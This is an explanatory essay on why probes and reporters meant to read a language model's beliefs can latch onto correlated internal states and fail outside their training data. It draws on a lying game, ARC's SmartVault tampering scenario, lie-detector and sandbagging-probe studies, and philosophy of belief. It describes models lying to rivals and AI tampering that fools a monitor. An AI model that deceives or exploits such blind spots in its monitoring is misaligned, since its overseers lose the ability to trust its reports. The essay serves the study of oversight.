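# Why probes that track correlates of belief fail outside their training data

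## How probes and reporters are meant to read a model's beliefs

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict some property from these activations. A reporter is any trained system, up to a full language model, that answers questions by using another model's internal states, and a probe is the simplest kind. AI safety researchers hope these tools will show what a model believes even when the model's own answers are false. Belief here means a state with content that the model relies on as true when it produces answers or actions; the next section refines this definition. A probe or reporter may instead learn to read some other internal state that agreed with the model's beliefs on every training example, and its answers will be wrong when that state and the beliefs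 differ.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports what looks like a case of this in a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Google's language model Gemma-2-9B on this game by reinforcement learning, and the trained model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe on ally trials only and tested it on rival trials. A good truth probe scores a rival trial where the true bit is 1 higher than one where it is 0, but this probe did so in only about 6 of every 1,000 comparisons. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, got every comparison right from the same activations.

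On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same number, so the ally data couldn't determine which of the two the first probe would follow. On rival trials, its scores followed the prescribed answer. The second probe had the advantage of about twice as many examples, including rival trials labelled with the true bit. Because the prompt states the bit outright, the second probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu's result shows that the bit could still be recovered, but it doesn't show that the model believed it.

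### How a linear probe is fitted

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token by adding its own values to the numbers in the previous layer's list. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore yields 640 lists, or about 2.6 million numbers, and a typical probe reads one of those lists.

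Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual recipe. They begin with statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one 1 for true or 0 for false. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer and one position, the full stop at the end. In these models each position can draw only on the text before it, so the last position is the one that can have gathered up the whole sentence. They subtract the average over the training set and then fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability that a statement is true as

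$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *μ* is the training average and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. Fitting means adjusting *w* until *p* is high for the statements with label 1 and low for those with label 0. *w* defines a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score depends on how far along that direction its activations lie. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues repeat the procedure at every layer, fitting a separate *w* each time. Jayabahu fits probes in nearly the same way, but adds a penalty on large weights and uses activations from the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

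The labels in this recipe describe the world. Nobody has a list of what Llama believes about Paris, so the experimenter uses a list of which cities are in which countries and assumes that the model knows its geography. That assumption is safe for Paris, but training on these labels favors any quantity in the activations that correlates with them, whatever role that quantity plays in the model. In Jayabahu's runs on Llama-3.1-8B, an ally-only probe had 4,096 weights and roughly 350 training examples. With so many more weights than examples, many different directions will usually separate the training examples perfectly. The penalty on large weights then selects one of them by a criterion unrelated to belief.

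### What a score means

Most experiments on probes measure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An example with five invented statements is small enough to work out by hand.

| Statement | Truth | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
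| Paris is in France | true | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Munich is in Germany | true | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Athens is in Greece | true | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Beijing is in Germany | false | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Three true statements and two false ones make six true-false pairs. Probe A orders all of them correctly except the Athens statement and "Paris is in Australia", so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Probe B orders only that pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1/6, or 0.17.

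A probe that scored at random would have an AUROC near 0.5. Probe B is well below that, and reversing its scores would make it as good as Probe A. An AUROC near 0 is therefore a sign that the probe has plenty of information but ranks the answers in reverse, whereas if the model no longer represented the truth, the probe should score near 0.5. Jayabahu's ally-only probe has an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, which would become 0.994 if its scores were reversed. But reversing the scores wouldn't fix the probe, because it would ruin its performance on the ally trials it was built for. A monitor would have to know in advance which trials need reversing, which is close to knowing which answers are lies.

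AUROC also does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false". If a probe gave the three true statements 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the two false ones 0.96 and 0.95, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though a cut-off of 0.5 would label all five as true.

### Training data and deployment

Before trusting a probe, researchers hold back part of the labelled data (30% in Jayabahu's case) and test the probe on it. This catches a probe that has merely memorised its training set, but not one that reads the wrong state, because the held-back examples come from the same mix of situations as the training examples, so the right and wrong states agree just as well in both.

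In deployment, a monitor receives unlabelled inputs, and many of them may be out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different range or mix of situations than the training examples. Some of these will be disagreement cases, in which the model's belief no longer matches the correlated state that it matched in training. If the probe reads the correlated state, it fails on these cases, and its accuracy on held-back data doesn't predict the failure.

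Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities. From the fourth layer of Llama onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked true statements below false ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes had picked up surface features of the sentence before the model had computed whether it was true. If so, those early layers may have contained no belief to read, and the high scores on plain statements hid this.

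### From probes to reporters

A probe answers one fixed question with one number. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built reporters that take questions in ordinary English. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with some extra training. It receives a question and a few placeholder tokens, and the researchers add activations from the model under study at those placeholders. The training set of about a million examples included questions about instructions in the studied model's prompt, requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations, and yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?". In one test, the studied models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

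Researchers already ask these oracles about belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers give an oracle activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a model and ask whether that model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They ask with the two options in both orders to cancel any preference for the last option. They trained the oracle with Karvonen and colleagues' method, so its answer depends on how well training on prompts, missing words and simple classification generalizes to questions about a model's view of its own situation.

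### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the general form of the problem in December 2021, before these tools existed, and called it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to keep a diamond safe. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge from the predicted video whether the outcome is good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people like.

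Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. Yet the predictor seems to have the relevant information. If it predicts an image of a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its calculations must include the tampering somewhere. ARC proposed adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it keeps answering honestly in hard ones.

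To show how the hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which fixing some values lets one compute the probabilities of the others. The two nets need not have the same variables. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. The reporter that ARC wants, called the direct translator, converts the values the predictor has worked out into the human's variables. The reporter that ARC fears, called the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a human would conclude from watching.

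| Case | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Human's label for "Is it there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief is stopped | on the pedestal | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: open theft | gone | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| Training: clumsy tampering, then theft | gone | obvious sign of tampering | no | no | no |
| Deployment: tampering nobody can detect | gone | diamond | none | **no** | **yes** |

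Training loss is a sum of penalties, one for each training example, that grow with the gap between the reporter's answer and the label. The two reporters give the same answers in the first three rows, so their losses are equal. Christiano and colleagues do not think it is obvious which of the two training would produce. The last row is not a training example, so it does not affect the loss. Adding it would make things worse, because a human who has been fooled would label it "yes", and training would then penalise the direct translator for its correct answer.

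To get better labels, Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that an onlooker would miss, and then label the result. This penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that simulates a very thorough onlooker who checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of. The second reporter fits all the labels, but it can still go wrong when the AI finds a trick that no human would have thought of.

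ARC limits the problem to clear cases, in which the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake counts as a clear case, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not. In 2021 ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would make significant progress, or at least have a clear sense of why the problem is hard. LessWrong's topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, last edited in January 2025, still lists it as an open problem.

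A reporter that never simulates the human could still read the wrong internal state. Some of a system's states may represent something other than its own beliefs, such as what it predicts the thief expects or the output of one specialised part, and one of these may have matched its beliefs throughout training. A reporter that reads such a state has the same training loss as the direct translator, but misreports the system's beliefs the first time the state and the beliefs differ.

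## What makes an internal state a belief

Whether a probe has misread a system depends on which of the system's states are beliefs. A system can represent something without treating it as true. For example, it may represent what a thief expects to find, or store a line from its prompt. A first test is whether the system uses the representation in the ordinary way when it decides what to do. If it doesn't, it doesn't fully believe it. Passing this test doesn't establish belief, because a person can rely on a premise for the sake of argument without believing it, and a system might rely on a state for one kind of answer and ignore it for every other kind.

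### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

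Information here is mutual information, the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the property:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

*H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the property *Z* before looking at the activations *h*, and *H(Z|h)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the secret bit in Jayabahu's game is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the initial uncertainty is one bit, and activations that determine the bit's value carry one bit of information about it. A probe that does well on unseen examples is evidence of such information. But on ally trials the prescribed answer equals the true bit, so the activations carry the same amount of information about both. Activations that always indicate the wrong value also carry one full bit, because the measure ignores sign.

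To test the use condition, which is causal, Harding proposes altering the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the system then does its task worse. The test covers every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Keeping everything else the same is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties at once.

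We attribute misrepresentation to a system to explain its errors. Harding imagines that the language model BERT, trained to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if some state in BERT has the function of tracking parts of speech and misrepresented this one. The same idea separates a false belief from a correct record of something else. If a state tracks where the thief expects the diamond to be, the thief's mistake doesn't make that state wrong. But if the system used the state as its own view of where the diamond is, and so sent a guard to the wrong room, the state would be a false belief.

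*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success at a task. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. The second objection matters more for belief, because people expect a belief to serve whatever task comes up.

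### The uncle who is always wrong

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an example of why carrying information is not enough to make an internal state a belief. A forecaster earns rewards for predicting share prices accurately but can rely only on the advice of an uncle who is systematically wrong. The forecaster therefore reverses the advice. If the uncle puts the chance of a rise at 90%, the forecaster announces 10%, and the price falls. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle thinks, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he acts on the 90% and buys when he invests his own money.

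The loss used to train a probe penalises it for missing the labels, but no part of the loss rewards it for reporting the value that the model goes on to use. Training will therefore reverse any signal whose reversal matches the labels better. Suppose a model were systematically wrong about some subject and acted on its errors. A probe trained on true labels from that subject could learn to correct the errors. It would score very well, but its output would not show that the model was acting on falsehoods.

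### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree, and a state can do well on any one of them without being a belief.

| Criterion | What it requires | What could meet it without being a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | "True and easy to verify online" |
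| Coherence | The values fit together under negation, "and", "or" and rewording | "True in some imagined world" |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | "Most people believe this" |
| Use | The model draws on the state, in the role of a belief, to produce its output | A supposition, for as long as it is in force |

Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. It can be tested only on questions that people can label with confidence, such as which country a city is in, and on those questions many other properties coincide with truth. Coherence can be tested without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a model's beliefs are coherent, its probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1. However, this test can't distinguish truth from other properties, because the probabilities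 of any claim and its denial add up to 1, including "most Westerners believe this" and "most Westerners don't believe this".

If the accuracy criterion were applied to stocks alone, the uncle's own view of the market would fail because it is always wrong, and the forecaster's reversed version would pass. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by requiring accuracy only where one would expect true beliefs. The uncle presumably knows whether it is raining and how many chairs are in the room. A method that reads those beliefs correctly, applied unchanged to stocks, gives his actual, mistaken forecast. To get accurate forecasts from him, one would have to reverse the reading for stocks but not for chairs. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips with the topic as a different decoding scheme, so the reversed reading fails the uniformity criterion as well as the use criterion.

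Their example of use is a model that advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers find the state that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, push it towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was relying on the state. But the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is doing. A model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will use them to mislead.

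### Four hard cases

Suppose a prompt mentions that a customer's birthday is 4 March and then asks for the total of an invoice. A probe may well find the date, correctly copied, in the activations. The state carries accurate information, so whether it counts as a belief depends on whether the model uses it. Erasing the date leaves the total unchanged, but the next question might be about the birthday. People have countless beliefs that they aren't using at any given moment, so the state should count as unused only if the model wouldn't draw on it even when the date mattered. Harding ties use to a single task, which is a problem here because the date fails for the invoice but could pass for a wider set of questions.

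Jayabahu's game is a harder version. A model that reliably tells rivals the opposite of the secret bit must use the bit somewhere in its computation. The second probe may have read a copy of the bit just before the answer, and that copy could be an input to the computation or a leftover from it.

Someone asks a model to suppose, for the sake of argument, that Paris is in Germany and to name the official language in Paris. If the model answers "German", it has relied on the supposition, and erasing the supposition would change the answer. The supposition therefore meets Harding's use condition for that question. It can also be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true at world *w*" as a structure that satisfies coherence without being belief. Accuracy counts against this supposition only because it is false, and would not distinguish a true supposition from a belief.

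The phrase "in the role of a belief" in Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion separates believing from supposing. A model might be asked to suppose that Paris is outside France. If it picks the French railway timetable for a trip to Paris once the exercise is over, it was only supposing. If every supposition in a probe's training prompts were true, training would not favor a probe that tracks what the model believes over one that tracks what it is supposing.

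*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, in character, and describes its posture and gaze between lines of dialogue. At least three internal states could each be shaping part of this text: the claim that the documents are safe, the character's knowledge of the incident, and a recognition that the scene is fiction. We therefore can't identify the model's belief just by finding a state it uses within the scene. As with a supposition, we have to check what the model relies on outside the role.

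This can put use in conflict with accuracy. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini almost always dropped such test roles when told it could stop, but that a prompt telling it that it was Qwen, another company's model, was much harder to undo. They think the Qwen prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, the model is using a state that is false about something one would expect it to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, which would suit a misinformed model, but judged reasonableness much harder to test. Use should take priority in this case, because a definition that ruled out false beliefs would be useless for finding out when a system is mistaken.

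A model's estimate may drive one output but not others. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60% chance of kidney disease, then turns down a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. By the model's own estimate, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The model may be cautious about bets, or the 60% may drive only the number it states. In the latter case, Harding's conditions, applied task by task, would count the state as a representation for the question but not for the bet. Uniformity doesn't help, because it compares subjects rather than kinds of output. Whether the state counts as a belief depends on how widely the model uses it, which is a matter of degree.

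In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how often a model's outputs don't fit a single degree of belief. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model for one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single number representing the model's degree of belief. Without restrictions, one number could encode any behavior, so they required each decision to become more likely as the degree of belief rises.

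For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions, and a belief inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers, with the correct ranking roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also responded differently when the same decision was reworded and often needed more confidence to act when it was framed as a bet. So in strong models, at least for single yes-or-no unknowns like these, one estimate seems to drive most outputs. However, Smolin and Wilder looked only at outputs, so a probe may still read a different state from the one that produces them.

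Reliance alone is therefore too loose a definition of belief. A state is a belief to the extent that it carries information about some matter and the system relies on it across the answers and actions that depend on that matter, including after the system stops supposing something or playing a role. A belief can be false. A correlated state carries the same information on the training examples, but the system doesn't rely on it this broadly.

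### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs at all. Bender and colleagues (2021), quoted by Levinstein and Herrmann, describe a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a language model on its own has no real knowledge, because basically all it does is predict sequences of words.

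Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she will still form beliefs about companies because they help her make money. Likewise, keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, because in some environments an organism or a program gains nothing from accurate beliefs, or from beliefs of any kind. Their reply leaves part of the objection unanswered, since a skeptic can grant that something inside a language model correlates with truth and still deny that it belongs to a model of the world, or that it can be true or false.

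Shanahan has since said that readers took him for more of a skeptic than he is. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He argues that it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and adjust what they do. A person can go and see whether a pot is full of water, but a plain chatbot can't. The word fits better as a system gains images, web access, the ability to run code or a robot body. On this view, the word fits poorly in a game with a one-bit answer, like Jayabahu's, and better for an agent that checks a file before editing it.

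In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible, though unproven, that language models have degrees of confidence. They argue that even if models do, the confidence levels researchers report may generally be wrong, because the experimental methods may not track the models' actual confidence.

If the skeptics are right, the failure can still be described without the word "belief". It requires two internal states that both fit the training labels, where the probe reads one and the other drives the outputs people care about. Jayabahu's ally-only probe ranked the rival trials backwards whether or not Gemma believed anything about the bit. But we could no longer call the result a misreport of the model's opinion, and most talk of lying would no longer apply, because, as Smith and colleagues note, an agent with no beliefs can't really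 mislead anyone.

A different view of belief poses a bigger problem for probes. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behavior, even if no internal state corresponds to it. They give the analogy of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could exploit this habit even if the program's search found each such move separately and no part of the program represented "discovered attack". If some of a language model's beliefs are like this, there is no single state for a probe to find. A probe that scored well in training would be detecting something that merely correlated with the belief, and there would be no better state to probe instead.

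### Whether one model has one set of beliefs

A model might also have beliefs without having a single set of them. Smith and colleagues think model beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the philosophical dispute over what would hold such beliefs. The trained network is an unlikely candidate because its behavior varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it well. Many philosophers would instead attribute the beliefs to the network as it runs in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add that they might belong to a persona, the character that a model adopts within one conversation or across many.

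Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that almost nothing connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. They reply that the model also uses the results of earlier processing to produce each new token. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. That is far more information than the transcript contains, but it doesn't by itself show that a belief lasts.

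Smolin and Wilder give some idea of how much conversations with the same model can differ. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, so the conversations also had a lot in common.

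If beliefs belong to conversations or personas, a probe's readout should be judged against the conversation or persona that produced the activations. Probes would still fail outside their training data in the same way, even on Birch's view, because a probe reads the activations from a single step. The labels used in experiments are less secure, because researchers often ask a model what it believes in a neutral setting and then assume that it still believes the same thing under a prompt that pushes it to say otherwise. If the prompt has changed the belief, the old label is wrong, and a probe that disagrees with the label may have read the model correctly.

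## When agreement in training fails to carry over

The argument that a probe or reporter may go wrong outside its training data has five premises:

1. The system holds internal states that it does not believe.
2. Some of these states agree with its beliefs on every training example.
3. The labels on those examples fit the belief and the other state equally well.
4. Fitting may produce a readout that follows the other state, or a mixture of the two.
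5. The belief and the other state give different answers on some inputs in deployment.

A readout fails in this way only if all five premises hold. Premise 3 follows almost directly from premise 2. Premise 4 depends on how researchers fit the readout, and premise 5 on where people use it.

### How often the readout errs

Let *B* be the belief and *C* the correlated state, each with the value yes or no. If a readout *R* always equals *C*, it is wrong about the belief exactly when *C* differs from *B*:

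$$P_{\text{deployment}}(R \neq B) = P_{\text{deployment}}(C \neq B)$$

Training accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. If the readout matches *C* on all but a small fraction ε of inputs, its error rate is within ε of the value the formula gives.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI considers 10,000 plans. In 9,000 of them the diamond disappears and the video shows it. In 700 the diamond stays and looks safe, and in the other 300 it disappears but still looks safe. A readout that checks only whether the diamond looks safe judges 97% of the plans correctly but gets all of those 300 wrong. Its 3% error rate understates the danger, because the AI will carry out only plans that the readout approves. The readout approves 1,000 plans, and the diamond disappears in 300 of them, so a planner that picks at random among approved plans fails 30% of the time, ten times the readout's overall error rate.

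### States that a system holds without believing them

Networks often retain information that doesn't help with their task. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each picture in a clothing dataset one of ten colors and trained a network to name the garment. When they chose the colors at random, color was useless for the task, but a linear probe could still read it from the network's activations. An image classifier like this has no beliefs on most accounts, but the experiment shows that a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the network's answers.

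*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides behavioral evidence that language models can work out both the correct answer to a question and the answer a character would give. Three models answered factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study kept only the questions that every model answered correctly as the assistant and falsely in character, which left 8,916 responses. These results don't show that both answers are present in a model's activations at the same moment, but a model that keeps track of the facts while playing a character would need both.

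A state that merely correlates with belief can match it throughout training because of how researchers build the training set. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that several lie detectors learn from data in which the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, tells the model to be honest or deceptive. Any activation pattern that tracks the instruction then predicts the label perfectly. Likelihood also tends to track truth, because training models to be honest makes true answers more probable than false ones.

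Chance can produce the same agreement in a small dataset. If *C* differs from *B* on one input in 1,000, a random training set of 350 examples has a 70% chance of containing no disagreement case. A further 150 held-back examples have an 86% chance of containing none, so there is about a 61% chance that neither set contains one. A million inputs to a monitor will include about 1,000 disagreement cases.

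### What the labels leave open

Like ARC's two reporters, any two readouts that agree on every training example have the same training loss. In terms of probability, the labels leave the odds between them unchanged:

$$\frac{P(\text{readout follows } B \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{readout follows } C \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{readout follows } B)}{P(\text{readout follows } C)}$$

When two candidate labels agree on every training example, ten thousand more examples of the same kind wouldn't change the odds that the probe tracks one rather than the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and notes that it makes the meaning of the fitted score ambiguous. The fit may still have a single best solution, and the states the two labels describe need not lie along separate directions in the activations.

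Evidence other than labels could help show whether a probe tracks a fact or what a human believes about it. A researcher might search the network by hand for a neuron that is active when the diamond is present. Christiano and colleagues worry that this neuron could instead represent "human thinks there is a diamond", but suggest that its connections to other neurons might rule this out. They expect this to work for simple networks. It is harder when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, because a reporter could then construct the concept from scratch instead of finding it.

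### Which state a linear probe follows

A model with just two directions shows what can settle the matter when the labels don't. It is an illustration, and real activations are much messier. Let the belief *b* and the correlated state *c* each be +1 or −1, and let the activations be

$$x = \alpha b\,u + \beta c\,v$$

Here *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1, and α and β are the strengths with which the network encodes the two states. The probe's score is *w · x*, and its sign is the probe's answer. Suppose that *b = c* on every training example. Among all the probes that score at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones, choose the one with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Its weights are

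$$w = \frac{\alpha u + \beta v}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}, \qquad \text{so its score is} \qquad w \cdot x = \frac{\alpha^2 b + \beta^2 c}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}$$

The probe's score is a weighted average of the two states, with each state weighted by the square of its strength. With α = 1 and β = 2, the probe's coefficients are 0.2 on *u* and 0.4 on *v*, and it scores +1 or −1 on every training example. On a disagreement case with *b* = +1 and *c* = −1, it scores (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which is wrong. With the strengths swapped, it would score +0.6 and be right, but it would still mix the two states.

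The result depends on choices that have nothing to do with belief, such as how the probe's weights are penalised. Many researchers penalise the sum of the absolute weights instead of the squares, to get a probe that uses few activations. If *u* and *v* are two individual activations, this penalty puts all the weight on the stronger one, and the score on the disagreement case drops from −0.6 to −1. If the two are equally strong, the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a similar known result, that such a penalty selects arbitrarily from a group of correlated features.

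Some researchers also rescale every activation to the same spread before fitting. In the two-activation case, this makes α and β equal, so the disagreement case scores 0. The effect is weaker when a network represents each state across thousands of activations, but the same training data could still yield probes that follow different states.

A state that correlates with belief can easily be represented more strongly than the belief itself. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that an easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in a network's activations than a hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. If language models behave similarly, a property that is easy to compute, such as whether a sentence sounds familiar, could account for much more of the variation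 than a belief that takes many steps to work out.

Tests on language models give this some support. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some other feature is more salient than truth. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions and are meant to generalize to hard ones. No method was reliable, and combining the two kinds helped only partly. They note that the usual test sets often contain no feature more salient than truth, so good results on them may overstate how well the methods work.

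Strength is only part of the explanation, however. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the training activations vary along them. They used labelled examples from the new datasets to search for a few components that would transfer, but still fitted the weights on role-play data alone. With about 15 of these components, the two scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The same number of components chosen for their high variance did far worse.

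So the role-play data could support a good probe, but ordinary fitting didn't find it. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the whole probe. This is consistent with a probe that relies on the wrong features, but it also shows that signal strength alone can't identify the right ones. Yoo and Skapars had more success when they went beyond the labels and asked a language model to describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and rate how well it would generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The experiment concerns deception labels in one model, and Yoo and Skapars did not test what the components do inside it.

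Mixtures seem to be common. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes for concepts often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it. The layer also mattered in the secret-bit game. Jayabahu's ally-only probes, trained with the same labels at each layer, ranked the rival trials correctly at earlier layers and in reverse order at later ones, so "may" is the right word in premise 4.

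### What disagreement cases change

The obvious remedy is to add correctly labeled disagreement cases to the training data. In the two-direction model with α = 1 and β = 2, let *p* be the weight on *u* and *q* the weight on *v*. The agreement cases require *p* + 2*q* ≥ 1, and the disagreement cases require *p* − 2*q* ≥ 1. Adding these gives *p* ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so a single disagreement case is enough to make the weight on the correlated state zero.

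This result holds only for a probe that fits every example with the widest possible margin. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyzed fitting the same arrangement of points by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally, so the agreement cases, which are the majority, increase the weight on *v*. Later steps remove that weight very slowly. The correlated state's contribution, relative to the belief's, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. It shrinks even more slowly when disagreement cases are rarer.

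Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on neural networks by making two copies of each image in a set, one with an added feature that matched the label and one with the feature reversed. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added feature.

The usual probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, has a similar problem. In the two-direction model, it keeps some weight on *v* as long as disagreement cases are in the minority. A cruder probe uses the average activation of the true examples minus that of the false ones as its direction. If a fraction *r* of the examples are disagreement cases, this direction is proportional to α*u* + (1 − 2*r*)β*v*. With α = 1 and β = 2, the probe classifies disagreement cases correctly only if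 they make up more than 37.5% of the training set.

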